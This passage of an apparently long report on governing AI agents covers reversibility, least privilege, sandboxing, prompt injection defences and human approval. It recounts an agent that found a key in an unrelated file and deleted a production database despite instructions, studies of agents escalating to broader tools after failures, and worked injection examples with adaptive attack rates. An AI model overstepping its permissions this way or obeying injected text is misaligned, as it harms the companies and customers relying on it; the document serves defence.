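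If RAC can't find a reversal for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. A sent email can't be reversed, so RAC would skip it and could count the rollback as complete. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which puts unknown actions in R4, is safer.

Compensating for an action often does not fully undo it. The airline may keep a fee, and a customer who received a wrong invoice still knows about it after the company sends a correction. Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents whose actions were mixed in with it. If one agent creates an order and another ships it, cancelling the order does not bring the parcel back.

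Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for a reversal before the agent acts. A person writes down in advance how each tool can be reversed and gives each reversal a score. For a reversal with a cost, the score is

score = w × (1 − loss)

where w is the person's confidence in the reversal and the loss is a number from 0 to 1 for what it can't recover. A plan gets the score of its weakest step. Suppose an agent wants to book a hotel that it can cancel free of charge, scoring 1, and a flight with a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.25, the flight scores 0.675, and so does the plan. POLAR blocks anything below 0.8, so the agent can't make the booking.

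Kang and colleagues tested six models, with and without POLAR, on customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score improved with POLAR in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models did better with POLAR, but the two that had scored highest without it did worse, and one of them fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The task score measures whether the agent did its job. The study did not measure how much harm the blocking prevented, so a company considering such a rule would know little about its benefit.

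Most research on agents doesn't deal with reversal. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) include any rollback mechanism.

### Delayed execution

The only sure way to prevent an email's effects is to stop it before it is sent. With delayed execution, the agent's action goes into a queue, and the company can cancel it until the delay ends. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way.

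Cordon queues everything that leaves the company. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks normal. Cordon holds the message and traces the summary back to the log, so it can block the message if the key's contents might have ended up in it. After releasing a message, Cordon can only keep a record for whoever has to deal with the consequences.

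Delay works only if someone or something finds the mistake in time. Two days is usually enough to notice a missing database, but if the agent merges two customers with the same name, nobody may notice until one complains about getting the other's bill. If the company finds and cancels 70% of wrong actions within two days, the recovered share for actions it can't reverse later is at most 70%, well short of the 92% needed in the example.

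Some tasks are impossible if the agent holds all its messages until the end. For example, an agent that needs a supplier's answer before it can place an order has to send the question first. For such tasks, the company has to either let the agent send some messages early or give up on using an agent.

### Building caution into the agent's objective

All these methods act on the agent from outside. An older line of research tried to make the agent itself avoid unnecessary damage. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward covers only the task, the program does not learn to avoid side effects. Amodei and colleagues raised this problem in 2016. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room quickly will knock over a vase that is in the way.

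Nobody can list every object that a robot should not break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore proposed a general penalty for closing off future possibilities:

total reward = task reward − β × d

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to another state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The sum runs over all |S| possible states, and β sets how much the penalty counts.

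Suppose a room has two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four possible states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four, since it could later break either vase or both. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so d = 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, so d = 0.75. With β at 10, the penalty for breaking one vase is 5 points, so an agent that would gain 1 point from a shortcut through the vase will walk around it. The agent will still do damage that the task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, if the reward is large enough.

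Krakovna and colleagues designed the formula to avoid the faults of simpler penalties. One such penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It is 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

The choice of baseline can also cause bad behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase before it falls off a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

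Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. This comparison misses delayed damage, such as when the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks later, so they also project the outcomes of acting and of doing nothing into the future. They tested the method in small grid worlds and did not claim it was a complete solution.

An office has far too many states for this calculation. A database with 300 records, each either present or deleted, has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The formula also gives every state the same weight, so losing a useless possibility counts as much as losing a valuable one. It penalises a leaked secret only if the description of the world includes what outsiders know.

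Waghmare and Sufi cite the penalty as a forerunner of their classes. But like Kang and colleagues, they apply reversibility to language-model agents by checking each action from outside, without changing the model. A company can add such a check to a model it rents, whereas the developer decides whether to put a penalty in the training reward.

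## Limiting what the agent can reach

A company may be able to prevent an action it can't reverse by withholding the permission the action requires. For example, if the agent that merges customer records has no permission to delete them, the company doesn't need to know how often it would try. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its current task needs, but most agents have far more. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent can by default call any of its tools at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling it.

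### Why an instruction is not a restriction

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt. An instruction such as "never delete anything" makes a deletion less likely, but the agent's password still permits it. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume despite instructions against destructive commands. Software outside the model can enforce the limit by blocking the command, whatever the model's reasoning.

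*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use more power than they need. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent had three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, it could read the calendar or open the whole workspace, including email. The researchers also made the ordinary tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection.

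Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios when there was still an ordinary one they hadn't tried. The most careful models stayed below 10%, but they too became less careful after a failure. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, when one credential didn't work, the PocketOS agent looked for another.

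Better instructions help agents avoid high-risk tools, but not reliably. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight models, telling them how powerful each tool was and instructing them to use the least powerful one. In the best result, an agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-risk tool, up from 18.8%. In the remaining scenarios, it still used one or didn't finish.

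### The main restrictions

Each restriction lowers a different part of the expected-harm formula, and most of them make the agent less useful:

| Restriction | What it lowers | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Blast radius, if the account has fewer permissions than an employee's | Someone has to set it up and maintain it |
| Least privilege | Blast radius and the probability of harm | The agent gets stuck when it lacks a permission |
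| Keys with one purpose and a short life | Blast radius and the probability that a forgotten key does harm | Long jobs stop when a key expires |
| Separate test and production systems | Blast radius | A person has to move finished work across, and some faults appear only with live data |
| Backups the agent can't change | Severity | Almost none, apart from storage |
| Limits on spending and on the number of actions | Severity and blast radius | Large but legitimate jobs take longer |
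| A sandbox with restricted network access | Blast radius and the probability of harm | The agent can't freely download software or look things up |

A separate account also lets the company trace what the agent did and cut off its access without locking out an employee.

A spending limit lets a company set the worst financial loss instead of guessing it. Suppose an agent that gains 20 dollars per task can pay out at most 500 dollars a day, and someone checks the account every evening. The most it can lose before anyone notices is 500 dollars, so the break-even failure rate is 20/520, or 1 in 26. Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar control in trading, where the system that sends orders to the exchange rejects any above a fixed size because nobody can undo an executed order.

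*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists an existing product's recommended settings for coding agents. These settings block permanent deletion and destructive database commands, stop the agent from reading passwords or keys, and require it to ask before changing a production system.

### How much usefulness the agent loses

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then with increasingly strict ones. The strictest setting allowed connections only to approved internet addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits, so the agents could not switch them off.

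Under the strictest setting, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5). The average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the largest increase, while Claude Sonnet 5's cost rose by only 21%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade.

Removing administrator rights could account for most of the drop in task completion. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of tasks without restrictions, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under the strictest setting. The agents were not told about the restrictions and encountered them only as errors, so the drop might be smaller for a company that explains the limits to its agent. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task only three times per setting, and they caution against using the results to rank the models.

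Such losses can still be worth accepting. Suppose restrictions stop an agent from completing 18% of its tasks, which cuts its average gain from 20 dollars to about 16. If they also reduce its reach from ten systems to one, the expected harm in the earlier example falls from 100 dollars to 10. The company goes from losing 80 dollars per task to gaining about 6.

### PocketOS as a checklist

These restrictions would have had very different effects on the PocketOS deletion, which the agent carried out with a key it found in an unrelated file:

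| Restriction | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A key that could only manage web addresses | Prevented the loss |
| No keys in files the agent could read | Prevented the loss |
| Separate keys for test and production, with only the test key in reach | Prevented the loss |
| A key with a short life | Prevented the loss only if the key had already expired |
| A sandbox with restricted network access | Prevented the loss only if it blocked the agent's connection to Railway |
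| Backups outside the deleted volume | Reduced the loss to an outage and the data added since the last backup |
| A separate account for the agent | None, because the agent used Crane's key |
| Limits on spending or the number of actions | None, because one command did the damage |

A key with narrower permissions would have been the most direct protection, since Railway would have rejected the deletion even after the agent found the key. But Crane may not have been able to create one, as Techzine lists keys without finer permissions among the infrastructure's weaknesses. He could still have kept the key out of the agent's reach, provided he remembered that the file existed.

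Independent backups would have made the loss much smaller, but the car rental firms would still have been without their bookings until PocketOS restored the data.

### The prevention theorem

Backups help only with harm that a company can repair. Nagaraj and Lee model three controls: review, which catches harmful actions; recovery, which repairs damage; and prevention, which makes some share of the irreversible actions impossible. They prove that irreversible harm can require prevention.

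The company sets a limit B on its expected shortfall, the average loss in its worst tasks. Let τ be the level at which it measures the shortfall, such as 99%. Let θ be the smallest loss an irreversible event can cause, and p the probability of such an event under the worst attack scenario considered. Without prevention,

expected shortfall ≥ θ × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

no matter how much the company spends on review and recovery. If the right-hand side is greater than B, the agent can't meet the limit without prevention.

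The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Total harm is the sum of separate losses, and the controls reduce each loss by a predictable proportion.
- Enough review and recovery can reduce recoverable losses almost to zero.
- Review and recovery have no effect on irreversible losses, which only prevention can reduce.
- The company measures its risk by expected shortfall and considers a finite list of attack scenarios.

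The theorem holds because spending on review and recovery can't remove irreversible losses. Even if the company spent enough to eliminate every recoverable loss, the expected shortfall would be at least as high as it is for the irreversible losses alone. At the 99% level, expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of tasks. If irreversible events happen in 0.5% of all tasks, they can make up half of that 1%. Each costs at least θ, so the average is at least θ/2.

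In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%. The expected shortfall is then at least $29,700, nearly twelve times the company's limit of $2,500. The cheapest design that met the limit made 99% of the irreversible actions impossible.

The theorem doesn't determine whether prevention is required when irreversible events are rare enough. With the same θ and limit, it requires prevention only if p is above 1 in 2,000. At the 99.99% level, which suits rare disasters better, the threshold is 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, a company would need about 600,000 runs without an irreversible event to show that its agent's p was below this threshold.

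### Whether approval counts as prevention

The proof is valid, but much of its conclusion comes from assuming that review can't affect irreversible losses. A manager who reviews a payment before it goes out can stop it. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, including irreversible ones.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of irreversible actions, the minimum shortfall falls to (1 − q) times its original size. They describe the theorem as a claim about how a particular system's controls work, "not a universal law". If reviewers stop 90% of irreversible actions, the minimum in the illustration falls to about $2,970, which is still above the $2,500 limit. At 92% it drops below the limit, but the agent still isn't acceptable, because many losses are larger than θ. The simulated shortfall without prevention was $147,979,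 so reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of irreversible actions to bring it under the limit.

Elsewhere in the same work, Nagaraj and Lee count a required confirmation step as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do alone. That definition preserves the theorem but covers two very different controls. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it through its account, whereas a deletion that needs a person's approval can still happen if that person approves it by mistake.

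Mistaken approvals can be common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background, some of whom wrote their own rules for what an agent could do. Those who did usually chose "ask" over "allow" or "never". Under their rules, agents took 148 actions that went beyond the users' requests, and users had approved 133 of them.

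Requiring approval beforehand therefore violates the theorem's assumption, but a weaker version still holds. Approval prevents only the harmful actions that people refuse, and a company that relies on it for irreversible actions needs to know what share of harmful actions that is.

### Setting permissions automatically

Writing separate permissions for every task by hand would take too long, so researchers have tried to derive them from the task itself. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules and update them as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The agent finds it and reads that Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes rules that allow the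 agent to read emails and post the summary.

One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. The instruction might trick the model into proposing a rule that allows this. But a separate program uses formal logic to compare each new set of rules with the old one. New rules that allow anything extra need approval, while rules that only remove permissions take effect immediately. Only 6% of the updates in the tests needed approval.

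Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. These results don't depend on a careful user, because the setting tested approved every expansion automatically. But the tests measured attacks by outsiders, not how many of an agent's own mistakes such rules would stop.

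Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, found that limiting permissions blocked much more work. A small language model read each task's description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed. Noyan measured exposure by adding up the permissions an agent received, with the most dangerous counting three times as much as the least. Limits based only on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed.

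Noyan decided in advance that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely grant unnecessary ones. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. The tasks came from an invented company, and the exposure score counts permissions, so an 84.4% reduction in exposure doesn't mean 84.4% less harm.

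Another way to find unnecessary permissions is by experiment. Coding agents read files of project rules, and an attacker can hide requests for extra access in them. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a program that checks these files by removing one permission at a time and running the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary and the program flags the file. It flagged all 314 malicious files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file. This works for software because a program can test the result, but it would be harder to test automatically whether an agent had written a good letter to a customer.

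### Why restriction remains incomplete

In open-ended work, nobody knows at the start which permissions the agent will need. The agent with Alice's to-do list could not have known that it would need Slack until it read the email. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that one set of permissions broad enough for every task will often exceed what any single task needs. Existing methods don't solve the problem of deciding what the rules should be, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Even a perfect set of rules has to leave the agent the permissions its task requires, so an agent that may merge customer records can still merge the wrong ones.

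Permissions can also be dangerous in combination, as with the customer search and email tools in the earlier inventory. Noyan tested rules that removed one permission from each risky pair. Applied to all of a department's permissions, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. A system that waited to block until the agent tried to use the second permission could avoid most of these errors, but Noyan did not test one.

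*ActGov* (2026) combines permissions for each task with bans that always apply, such as one on network actions prompted by untrusted content. A logic program searches the rules for gaps and conflicts before the agent starts work, but it can check only for dangers that someone has described.

Rules about individual tools don't help much when a tool is very general. A shell, which runs typed commands, lets an agent do almost anything its account can. Limits in the operating system are more effective here, because they also apply to any program the agent starts. A browser is harder to restrict. Blocking a website stops all use of it, so a site the agent needs has to stay unblocked, and the agent can usually do anything there that the logged-in user can. Progent's rules can't tell a safe click on a screen from a dangerous one.

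Sandboxes also fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's security tests, the people in charge thought a restriction was in place when it wasn't. Davidovich and colleagues guarded against this by testing every restriction before each run and refusing to start if one was inactive. Before starting an agent, a company can likewise check that a forbidden connection fails. Such a check catches a missing restriction, but not a weakness that nobody has thought to test.

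## Protecting the agent from hostile instructions

Through prompt injection, an outsider who can get text in front of an agent may be able to use any permission the agent has.

### How an injection works

Suppose the company in the earlier examples also has an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into its accounts. An employee asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The model produces a tool call that opens the first one, and the tool returns a supplier's name, an amount, a due date and an instruction for the reader to mark the invoice as urgent. The controlling program adds all of this to the text that the model reads next.

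The model should record the amount and the date and ignore the last line, because a supplier has no authority over the order in which the company pays its bills. But the model may produce a call that marks the invoice as urgent. The program runs that call because the agent's account has permission to set priorities, and the employee sees a finished job.

In this case the company pays one bill early. If the agent can also change suppliers' bank details, a similar line could send the payment to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the attacker never deals with the agent, whereas in direct injection the attacker types the instructions to the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data through indirect injection without the user doing anything.

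### Why it persists

Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection after the language most of them use. A badly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate, so the database treats the text as a value to store or look up, even if it contains a command.

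David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives the employee's request and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the invoice as data or train the model to give it less authority. Both make the model less likely to follow the instruction in the invoice, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

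AI companies have also said that prompt injection remains unsolved. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for attackers in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

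By July 2026 Anthropic sounded more confident. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The security researcher Bruce Schneier accepts that progress in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), but maintains that prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case. A company can therefore expect newer models to resist more attacks but can't treat any of them as immune.

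### Why an attack makes the loss hard to bound

An attacker can usually cause a larger loss than an ordinary mistake would, because the attacker chooses the target. Suppose the company pays 10,000 invoices a year, one for 400,000 dollars and the rest for about 500 dollars each. If the agent sends a randomly chosen payment to the wrong account, the loss will almost certainly be about 500 dollars. An attacker who can redirect one payment will wait for the large one, which costs the company 800 times as much. The attacker can also choose a Friday evening, when nobody will check the account until Monday.

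Nagaraj and Lee distinguish accidents, where chance determines when the harm happens and how large it is, from attacks, where the attacker chooses both. In their model, better detection can also lead an attacker with limited resources to choose irreversible actions. A company's past losses may therefore be a poor guide to its next loss, even if some of them came from attacks.

David C advises assuming the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The potential harm is still limited to what the agent can reach, as before, but an attacker has a reason to use all of that access to do harm, while an agent that makes mistakes is unlikely to.

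Attackers also have a reason to hide what the agent did, which leaves the company less time to repair the damage. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan that tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and none of the models withstood them all.

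### Tests against attackers who adapt

A developer can test an agent with a fixed set of hostile messages and report how many succeed. A real attacker whose message fails will write a different one, so attackers may succeed more often than the test messages did.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this matters. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Two of the 12 mainly deal with jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a developer's rules. The others cover prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. These were some of the results for injection:

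| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks untrusted text, or repeats the user's request after it | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
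| Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, so a company that relied on the 2% figure would have underestimated that rate by a factor of 48.

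Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. They conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but can't prove it is robust.

The tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could sometimes see a filter's confidence that a message was hostile. A criminal who emails an invoice to a company gets much less information. But the criminal may be able to buy the same product and practise on it, and the 76% result against MELON required no knowledge of the defence. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. For these reasons, a successful attack on a particular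 company could be less likely than the table suggests, but the original low rates are still not upper limits.

Training a model on more attacks may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that this training left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how well it prepares a model for a new one.

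### Injection rates in 2026

The following rates come from Gray Swan tests that gave the attacker up to 15 attempts. Schneier quotes the July figures from the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests. The December figures appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts | Published |
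|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% | December 2026 |

The December figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses version 2.0 of the company's injection benchmark, so they may not be comparable with the July figures. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica, the company pays for these public tests itself, although it has developed other benchmarks with Nvidia. The gap between the best and worst models is large enough to make choosing a model a security decision, particularly for a company that wants to run an open-weight model such as Nemotron without added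 safeguards.

OpenAI's figures show why a company has to check which kind of attack a rate covers. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection in October 2026, but 97.13% for indirect injection. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect attacks, the kind the invoice agent faces. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

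The success rate of attacks also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

VentureBeat reports that single attack attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. The environment or the attacker's methods may have changed between the tests, so the newer model was not necessarily weaker.

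The most encouraging result is for Opus 5 in a web browser. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. It also covers only the attacker tested, and one with a new method could do better.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In the first section's example, a filter that stopped 99% of hostile messages had about a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through. The same calculation, which assumes independent attempts, gives these chances of at least one success:

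| Success rate per attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |

Reducing the success rate of hostile instructions tenfold forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes an hour's work, but a minor one if a program can send the messages.

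Measured rates rise more slowly than this calculation predicts, probably because some cases are much harder to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in half of the cases and never in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only about half of the cases. A company can't rely on this slower rise, because its own agent may be one of the easy cases.

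The number of attempts can determine whether an agent is worth using. The agent that merges customer records gains the company $250,000 a year, but an attacker who took it over could cause a $2 million loss. Suppose one attacker a year makes 15 attempts and has a 2% chance of success, the July rate for Opus 5. The expected loss is $40,000, so the agent is still worth using. With ten such attackers acting independently, the chance of at least one success is about 18%, and the expected loss rises to about $366,000, more than the agent gains. At the 20% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attacker raises the expected loss to $400,000. The company can look up a model's rate, but it cannot reliably predict how many people will attack the agent.

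Repeated attempts give the company a chance to notice the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success. David C recommends keeping detailed logs and investigating failed tool calls, which may come from someone refining an attack. These measures won't help if the attacker has practised elsewhere.

### The Rule of Two

Since no model resists every injection, some defences limit what a hijacked agent could do. Meta's Rule of Two says that, within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

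- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The invoice agent has all three if it reads suppliers' documents (A), can look up the company's bank details (B) and can make payments (C). The company could remove A by letting the agent read only invoices that an employee has checked. It could remove B by running the agent on a test copy with no real accounts, although it could then no longer pay anyone. It could remove C by having the agent prepare payments for an employee to release.

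Each choice stops the hostile text from causing a serious loss, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. But this works only if the company removes the property completely. If it removes A by accepting invoices only from trusted suppliers, an attacker who takes over a supplier's email account can still reach the agent. If it removes C by requiring approval, an employee may approve a bad payment without reading it, a problem that Meta acknowledges.

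An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to send anything out or change anything before it reads internal records. A hostile instruction from the web might still be in the text the model reads, but the agent could no longer carry it out. The session guard in Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded attacks relied on a similar restriction.

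Meta gives no figures for how many tasks the rule would prevent an agent from completing. How much the rule limits an agent depends on its job. A research assistant may lose little by working without private data, but an email assistant that can't read strangers' messages is much less useful. Meta expects some popular uses to be hard to fit within the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

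The Rule of Two doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent had access to a production system and could change it, but no hostile text was involved. An agent with only those two properties complies with the rule and can still delete a database. Meta therefore presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, not a replacement for it.

David C recommends a related rule, which came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes material from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice but not to change the company's payment records, so an agent reading the supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to change them either.

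### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduces CaMeL, a system that separates an agent's planning from the untrusted material it reads. David C describes the paper as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design.

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request but never the contents of the documents, and writes the whole task as a short program. For the invoice, the program might open the document, extract the supplier's name, amount and due date, and record them in the accounts. The second model reads the invoice and extracts those three values, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

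The request for urgent treatment can't add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads it. The invoice may still cause the second model to return the wrong value, such as an attacker's account number when the task is to pay the supplier. The software tracks that the number came from the invoice, so a rule that allows payments only to accounts in the company's own records will block the payment.

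This is a stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate in a test, because ordinary software enforces the plan and the rules however the attacker words the message. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on CaMeL, did not include it among the 12 defences they attacked. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS mentions, also controls where information can flow.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of office tasks described earlier, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. If CaMeL reduced the number of tasks a company's agent completed by the same proportion, the average gain before losses would fall from 20 dollars per task to about 18. In the earlier example where 1% of tasks came under attack, the average loss was 104 dollars across all tasks, but only 4 dollars for ordinary ones. If CaMeL made the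 attacked tasks as safe as ordinary ones, the company would go from losing 84 dollars per task to gaining about 14. The improvement might be smaller because CaMeL's guarantee has gaps.

CaMeL can't detect a false value that the rules allow. If text in the invoice causes the second model to report $900 instead of $500, and the company's rules allow payments up to $1,000, the payment will go through. The second model can also give the user a misleading summary of a document without any harmful tool call. The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules, which someone has to write for each tool.

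CaMeL also doesn't suit some tasks. An agent told to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email can't plan its steps until it has read the email, but CaMeL is meant to prevent the email from determining those steps. When a tool call would break a rule but might be legitimate, the system can ask the user to approve it, though the protection then depends on whether the user spots the problem.

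## Human approval and stopping a running agent

Permissions and fixed rules can't settle every case, so someone or something has to judge the remaining actions. A company can ask a person to approve every action, or only certain kinds. It can also let a second model decide, or let the agent run while a person watches and can interrupt it.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
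| A person approves every action | Any harm the person recognises from the prompt | A decision at every step, and attention that fades |
| A person approves some classes, such as irreversible actions | Harm within those classes | Fewer decisions, but wrongly classified actions run unchecked |
| A second model approves | Harm it can infer from the request and the command | A short delay, a small fee and some blocked good actions |
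| A person watches and interrupts | Harm that builds up slowly | Someone's continuous attention |

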